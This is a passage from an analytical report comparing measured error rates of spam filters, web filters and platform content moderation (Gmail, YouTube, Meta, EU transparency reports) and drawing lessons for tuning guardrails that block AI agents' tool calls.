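SpamAssassin lost only about two of Mr. X's 9,038 legitimate messages and one of S. B.'s 6,231, but it missed a lot of spam, partly because the test barred filters from consulting online blacklists. The learned filter caught far more spam but lost more legitimate mail. Its loss rate was nearly ten times as high for Mr. X as for S. B., so a result from one person's mailbox may be far off for another person.

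A spam filter's error rates depend on its threshold as well as its design. In detailed results published by NIST, the US standards agency, a filter called SpamProbe missed 0.65% of the spam in the Enron collection when its threshold was set to lose 1% of legitimate mail. It missed 2.77% when set to lose 0.1%, and 15.3% when set to lose 0.01%. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 59%, because 0.01% of the legitimate mail is only about four messages.

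Cormack concludes that the popular free filters are good, but that other reports had exaggerated both their strengths and their weaknesses. Labelling errors can produce such differences. The original labels came from eight months in which a user, Mr. X, ran a spam filter and reported the mistakes they noticed. When Cormack and Lynam rechecked the messages on which filters disagreed with those labels, they found 421 spam messages labelled as legitimate and 8 legitimate messages labelled as spam. Under the original labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to lose about 4.5% of legitimate mail.

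### Gmail's published rates

Google says much less about how it measures Gmail's errors. In a blog post, Google (2015) reported that less than 0.1% of email in the average inbox was spam and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. The 0.05% is a false block rate, but the 0.1% is a share of the inbox and must be converted to get the share of spam that Gmail missed. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quotes a Google manager as saying that 50–70% of the messages Gmail receives are spam. If 60% are spam, an inbox with 0.1% spam would mean that Gmail missed about 0.07% of all spam.

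Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, both in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, about the 2024 holiday season, and on its current safety page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*. The safety page also says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If 0.1% of spam got through, that would be about 10,000 emails a minute.

Neither of the newer sources gives a rate for lost mail. Google (2023) reported that a new way of processing text had reduced Gmail's false positive rate by 19.4%, but did not give the starting rate, so readers can't convert this into a share of messages. The 0.05% from 2015 therefore appears to be the latest absolute figure.

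Google measured all these rates itself. If it used "Not spam" clicks to count lost mail, the figure would omit messages that nobody found in the spam folder. TREC's rates are older and come from far fewer people, but independent testers checked the labels and published the method.

### Methods that carry over to agents

The weight λ can also be set by the consequences of a block for agents, but it is often below 1. In the earlier invented example, a false block cost $2.56. If a dangerous call would destroy a week's work worth $3,000, λ is about 0.00085, so the guardrail should block any call with more than about a 0.09% chance of being dangerous. For build files that cost $5 to regenerate, λ is about 0.5 and the threshold rises to 34%. A single threshold for both would either block too many harmless deletions or put the week's work at risk.

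Scores would also prevent one faulty rule from blocking everything, as in SpamAssassin's date error. But a shell command offers much less evidence than an email. Graham's filter used the 15 most informative words in a message, and `rm -rf ./build` has only a few parts. Spam also has a distinctive vocabulary, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues note, but harmful commands often don't, because people use the same commands for ordinary work. An agent's filter would have to score other facts as well, such as whether the files have a backup, as Sahami and colleagues did when they added the sender's address and the time of arrival.

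Learning the scores from an operator's own traffic would be difficult. Graham used about 4,000 examples of spam. If 10 in 100,000 tool calls are dangerous, an operator would need a log of about 40 million calls to collect that many dangerous ones. Developers would probably have to set the scores by hand or use artificial examples, which may not resemble real accidents.

A spam folder is a soft block that sets a message aside so the reader can restore it. Operators could do the same with some agent actions, such as by moving files to a holding directory instead of deleting them. According to ITPro, Gmail also delays fewer than 0.05% of messages on average for closer phishing checks. A keyword match could similarly send a command to a slower reviewer instead of refusing it. Delays are more disruptive for an agent than for email, however, because an agent often needs the result of one call before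 it can choose the next.

Quarantine helps only if somebody checks it. Jackson, a Gmail product manager, admits in *How our spam filter works* (2007) to having stopped looking in the spam folder because legitimate mail never seemed to end up there. Graham warns that better filters make each false positive more dangerous because people stop checking the spam folder. A false block on an agent is more likely to be noticed than a lost email, because the agent usually gets an error message immediately.

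### Rates that do not carry over

Spam filters check mail in which spam is common. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate messages and catches 99.9% of spam. If 60% of messages are spam, more than 99.9% of its blocks are correct. If a guardrail had the same error rates and only 10 in 100,000 of an agent's calls were dangerous, about 17% of its blocks would be correct.

The total cost ratio changes just as much. If a false block were as bad as a missed dangerous call, the ratio for the earlier guardrail, with 9 catches and about 400 false blocks, would be 10 / (400 + 1), or about 0.025. Outlook's keyword patterns had a ratio of 2.01 at the same weight because 44% of the messages were spam, even though the patterns blocked a larger share of legitimate messages (2.1% against 0.4%) and missed a larger share of what they were meant to catch.

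People also read most emails separately, whereas an agent's task depends on a series of calls. At Gmail's false positive rate of 0.05%, a filter would have about a 10% chance of wrongly blocking one of 200 legitimate emails, or one of the calls in a 200-call task. The person would still get the other 199 emails, but one blocked call could stop the agent's whole task.

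## Error rates in content moderation and web filtering

The email studies mostly compared one filter with another. For several web filters and social media platforms, by contrast, errors were counted as the system became stricter or looser. Few of these systems are plain keyword lists. The large platforms rely mainly on trained models, so their figures are better evidence about the effects of strictness than about word matching.

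### Web filters at three settings

In 2002, a case about mandatory internet filters in libraries was pending before the US Supreme Court. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, wanted to know how much health information such filters blocked, and paid $200,000 for a test, according to Government Technology. As InternetNews' *Study* describes, University of Michigan researchers tried the results of health searches on six leading filters, using up to three levels of strictness. They also tested pornographic sites. On average, the filters blocked these shares:

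| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

If a filter checks 1,000 pornographic sites and 1,000 health sites, the least restrictive setting blocks 870 pornographic sites and 14 health sites, or about 62 pornographic sites for each health site. The intermediate setting blocks another 30 pornographic sites and another 36 health sites, or 1.2 health sites for each extra pornographic site. The most restrictive setting adds 10 pornographic sites and 190 health sites, or 19 health sites for each extra pornographic site. Because the published percentages are rounded, that last ratio could be as low as 9 or far above 19, but it is much worse than the intermediate setting's ratio.

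At the most restrictive setting, the filter blocks 240 health sites and 910 pornographic ones, an average of about one health site for every four pornographic sites. An operator who looked only at this overall average might find it acceptable and not notice how little the final increase in restrictiveness achieved.

The ratios also hold only if people visit both kinds of site equally often. If pupils request 100 health pages for every pornographic page, the intermediate setting blocks an extra 120 health pages for each extra pornographic page, and the most restrictive setting blocks an extra 1,900.

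KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) concludes that filters can block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information if schools and libraries avoid the strictest settings. But blocking rates varied widely by topic. At the intermediate setting, the filters blocked 27% of sites about condoms, as Government Technology reports, compared with 5% of all health sites.

Many institutions had chosen stricter settings anyway. InternetNews reported that only one of 20 school districts and library systems in a related survey used the least restrictive level.

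Today's filters may perform differently, but they still make both errors. *Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that filters often miss obscene content and can also block information on medical treatment, drugs and relationships.

### Word lists for web pages and comments

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a large collection of web text for training language models. To build it, Google deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". Most command denylists also block on a single match.

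*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) measured the word list's effect by rebuilding the collection without it. The rebuilt version had 395 million documents instead of 365 million, and 198 billion tokens instead of 156 billion, so the list had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. A longer document has more chances to contain a listed word, though some kinds of unwanted text may also be longer. Similarly, a longer agent task has more chances to run into a false block.

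The researchers then used a program to sort 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mostly sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The list therefore removed a lot of material unrelated to sex, but this doesn't mean the remaining 69% were all false blocks, since a political page can contain slurs that the list was meant to exclude.

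The list also removed documents unevenly across dialects, deleting an estimated 42% of those in African American English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned American English. The researchers found this by examining what the filter had removed. Nobody could have learned it from complaints, because people had no way of knowing that a filter had deleted their pages from a training collection.

Reddit's AutoModerator is closer to a working guardrail. Each community's volunteer moderators write their own rules, many of which match words or regular expressions. A rule can remove a post at once or hold it for a moderator to review. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators. They concluded that moderators needed audit tools to tune the rules and a better division of work between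 AutoModerator and people. The interviews can help explain how moderators deal with mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate a false block rate.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that AutoMod, a tool on the video streaming site Twitch, rarely flagged harmless messages overall. Most of the false positives came from one test collection, and nearly 73% of those errors contained profanity. The researchers suspect that AutoMod relies too heavily on swear words as a sign of hate. But that collection contains many swear words anyway, so the 73% alone isn't enough to tell how many of the errors they caused.

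### YouTube removes videos without waiting for review

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos and sends them to human reviewers. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home in 2020, the company had to either remove less content or remove many videos without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to remove more, knowing that it would also remove some permitted videos.

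BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020) gives the number of appeals, and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) gives the total removals for the second quarter. The last two rows of the table follow from the others:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
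| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals and appeals both nearly doubled, while the number of restored videos roughly quadrupled. This is good evidence that mistakes became more common, but we can't tell from these figures how common they were, because more than 97% of removals were not appealed.

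The true number was probably far higher than 163,000. YouTube says that in an ordinary quarter, human reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. Without reviewers, the company would have removed some of these. The BBC reports that three-quarters of all removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many owners may not have noticed the removal or cared enough to appeal.

YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than for other content, and removals in those two areas more than tripled. It also limited the harm from mistaken removals. A removal normally adds a strike to the owner's account, but YouTube stopped giving strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

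By August 2020, YouTube was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they would make the most difference. Its announcement doesn't estimate how much harmful material the stricter system caught that the old one would have missed, so this case partly shows the drawbacks of strictness but not the benefit.

### Meta loosens its rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded large spam attacks.

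The company kept looking for illegal and severe violations itself but relied more on users to report milder ones first. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing content, and in some cases added layers of review.

Later reports track both errors. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the clearest series for harmful material. Meta measures it as prevalence, the share of all content views that go to such material:

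| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December estimate) | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| April–June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Increased |
| July–September 2025 | Just under 10% of Facebook removals worldwide | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief doubling | 0.15–0.16% |
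| April–June 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals worldwide | 0.20–0.21% |

Prevalence tripled in a year and a half, but Meta attributes only part of the increase to looser enforcement. For early 2025, it cites both increased sharing and its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that prevalence rose because of those efforts and that the company took steps to limit the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mainly cites a change in how reviewers label the samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest increase to real-world events.

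Social Media Today points out that a change in labelling makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Meta also began using AI to help measure prevalence in 2026, which was a further change. The table therefore supports a trade-off between the two errors, which Meta acknowledged twice, but it does not show that the new policy caused a threefold increase.

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other, but a better detector can reduce both. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to language models that found violations its older systems had missed. Precision was 91% by then, slightly higher than before.

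Error rates can also jump suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. This bug and the Codex reviewer that OpenAI withdrew after four days are both reasons to measure false blocks after every update.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, argues that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. Removing fewer posts can reduce mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If a platform removes 100 posts and 15 of the removals are wrong, it can halve its mistakes by removing only 50 posts, with 15% of removals still wrong.

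Meta's removals did fall by a similar proportion. Automatic removals of harmful content dropped from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that moderation on Instagram in the EU shrank by 74% during 2025. These figures cover different places and types of content from the figures on Meta's US mistakes, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

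The distinction may not matter to people whose posts stay up, since fewer of them have posts wrongly removed either way, but it matters for judging the system. The later precision figures are more useful for that. Precision was over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and about 91% and 92%, respectively, by mid-2026. These figures look better than the 80–90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, although that estimate excluded spam attacks and may not cover the same set of removals.

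The same errors can look large or tiny depending on the denominator. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that Meta counted 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than 570,000 a day. These mistakes were about a tenth of all removals, but less than 0.1% of everything posted.

Free speech groups welcomed parts of the change. The American group FIRE said the change fitted its own proposals for platforms. The EFF, a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had recognised the mistakes caused by automated flagging, but criticised the company for loosening its rules selectively, in particular by allowing more hostility towards LGBTQ+ people.

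Critics say abuse has increased. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey of 7,000 users, mainly women and LGBTQ people. The survey documents these users' experiences but can't establish how common abuse was across Meta's platforms.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. Ynetnews reports its counts for the six months before and after the change, along with the total number of comments, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing one by the other gives the rates:

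| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 100,000 comments, before | Per 100,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | just over 30,000 | 314 | about 540 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

The number of threats rose fourfold, but their share of comments rose by about two-thirds, and the rate of bullying did not change. The number of threats is what matters to the politicians, but the rate is more informative for judging the filter because much of the rise came from the larger number of comments.

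Even the higher rates may have other causes. Meta began recommending more political content at about the same time, and a new president took office that month. The AI classification was only about 79% accurate, which could distort the measured rate of a category as rare as threats. Meta responded that its data showed the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. That could be true of Facebook as a whole even if comments to politicians became more hateful.

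### Published error rates in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to report on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems (European Commission, *DSA brings transparency*). The first reports to use a common template came out in early 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of the eight largest social media platforms.

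Each platform had to give three figures. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught, or one minus the miss rate. Precision has the same meaning as for a guardrail. None of the three is a false block rate, but together they imply one if the platform measured them on the same sample. With accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R*, the share of the sample that broke the rules must be

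(1 − *A*) / (1 + *R*/*P* − 2*R*)

and the number of legitimate items that the system flagged follows from that. The last column gives the result:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of legitimate items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 0.03% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 0.05% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 11% |
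| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 60% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 0.6% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | under 0.001% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 5.5% |

TikTok's figures imply that, of every 1,000 items in its sample, 964 broke the rules and 36 didn't, and that the system wrongly flagged 22 of those 36. Rounding makes this estimate imprecise, but the share of acceptable items wrongly flagged would still be above 40%. TikTok doesn't remove that much of its ordinary content, so its sample probably consisted almost entirely of material it had already removed.

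TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today, and TikTok reports the same number as its recall. If the two are the same measurement, the recall figure leaves out violations that nobody found. The precision figure is easier to interpret. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the half-year, so a 2.4% error rate among the automated decisions would mean about 2.5 million wrongful removals.

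Snapchat reports that its system catches 95% of rule-breaking items, with 94% precision and 84% accuracy, but these three figures can't all describe one sample. For every 100 rule-breaking items, such a system would miss five and wrongly flag about six harmless ones. Its accuracy would be about 90% even if the sample contained nothing else, and every harmless item it correctly left alone would raise that figure.

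YouTube's recall figure would mean that its software misses nearly all rule-breaking content from users, yet software first detected 95% of the videos YouTube removed in mid-2020. YouTube may define recall differently. Trujillo and colleagues also found that some platforms reported very different numbers of actions through the DSA's two reporting systems. LinkedIn, for example, reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative in one and 0.15 million in the other.

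A shared template is therefore not enough to make error rates comparable. A guardrail vendor that advertises 98% precision should also say what traffic it tested and how much of that traffic was dangerous. Otherwise, an operator can't estimate how often the product will block ordinary work.

### Why appeals do not measure false positives

EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That rate covers only appealed decisions, so it is not the error rate for all moderation decisions. Meta's precision estimates, which come from samples of its removals, put the share of mistaken removals at about a tenth.

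The gap can arise simply from who appeals. Suppose that a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 100,000 of those removals are wrong. All the numbers here are invented:

| Who appeals | Appeals | Posts restored | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of everyone | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 10% of people wrongly removed, 1% of the others | 19,000 | 10,000 | 53% |
| 1% of people wrongly removed, 3% of the others | 28,000 | 1,000 | 4% |

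The platform makes the same number of mistakes in every row. People who believe they have been wronged are probably more likely to appeal, as in the middle row, but professional spammers may appeal routinely. Restored posts make up at most a tenth of the mistakes in all three rows. YouTube's figures for mid-2020 have the same limitation. If its reviewers decided the appeals correctly, at least 1.4% of removals were mistakes, but the 50% success rate applies only to appealed removals.

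Selection is stronger still at independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms outside court. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), staff overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals for which the platform had sent them the content. In about two-thirds of removal cases, the platform sent nothing, and the centre decided for the user by default. Including those defaults would raise the overturn rate to about 84%, but they don't show that the removals were wrong.

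The number of appeals can also change for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Between those months, it began accepting cases about Instagram and suspended accounts.

Human moderators also make mistakes. *Watch Your Language* (2023) compared GPT-3.5's decisions with those of the moderators on Reddit's r/worldnews. Two raters then re-examined the 244 comments on which the model and the moderators disagreed. About 80 of these looked like false positives by the model, but the raters sided with the model in 48% of them, which nearly halved the apparent number of false positives.

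Meta avoids the selection problem by sampling from all the content it acts on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), one or two reviewers then label each item, and a third settles disagreements. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes estimating precision separately for each type of violation and adding up the mistakes, instead of applying the overall precision to the total. Meta does this because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items for spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, and an average dominated by spam could be far off for the smaller category.

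Counting complaints about an agent's guardrail has the same weaknesses as counting appeals. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly stopped about 400 of 100,000 calls. If users report 2% of false blocks, the operator receives eight complaints. If a new report button raises that share to 10%, the operator receives 40, although the filter has not changed.

Complaints could fall when the filter is failing, because users who have switched it off have nothing to report. Complaints are still a good way to find faulty rules, but estimating how many blocks are wrong requires a labelled random sample from the guardrail's log, with separate samples for rules that rarely trigger.

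### Applying this to agents

Before adding a stricter rule or lowering a threshold, operators can apply the Kaiser calculation directly by replaying a labelled log at both settings and dividing the extra false blocks by the extra dangerous calls caught. The break-even rule should use this ratio rather than the average for the whole filter. A filter that averages ten false blocks per catch might look worth running even if its latest rule added 200 false blocks and only one catch.

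Thresholds can vary with severity, as they did at YouTube and Meta, which fits the cost weights used for spam. Meta's practice of waiting for a report before acting on milder violations is reasonable only for agent actions that are easy to reverse, because the report arrives after the damage is done.

An appeal route helps a stalled agent only if the user or a more careful automated reviewer answers within minutes. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision, which may still be worthwhile for someone who wants an account back. After a successful appeal, someone should also review the rule, or it will block the same harmless command again.

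Content moderation also differs from agent guardrails in who is harmed when a filter misses something. When a platform leaves up a threat, the harm usually falls on someone other than the poster or the platform. A developer whose agent deletes the wrong directory often bears the loss and also benefits from the time a looser filter saves, so the developer is well placed to weigh the two. This doesn't hold for agents that handle patients' records or customers' money.

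Political pressure also makes platforms' choices a poor guide to the error rates people accept. In late 2024, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that "our error rates are too high". Northeastern University's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly* notes that the company was then facing more scrutiny from the incoming Trump administration over alleged bias against conservatives. Zuckerberg (2025) complained in his January announcement, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, that governments and older media had pushed for more censorship. Meta may have loosened its rules because of its measured mistakes, politics, or both.

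Removing a lawful post limits what someone can say in public, and the Digital Services Act gives EU users a right to challenge the decision. A blocked shell command rarely limits anyone's speech, so an operator can usually treat it as lost time and money, unless the agent is writing or publishing on someone's behalf.
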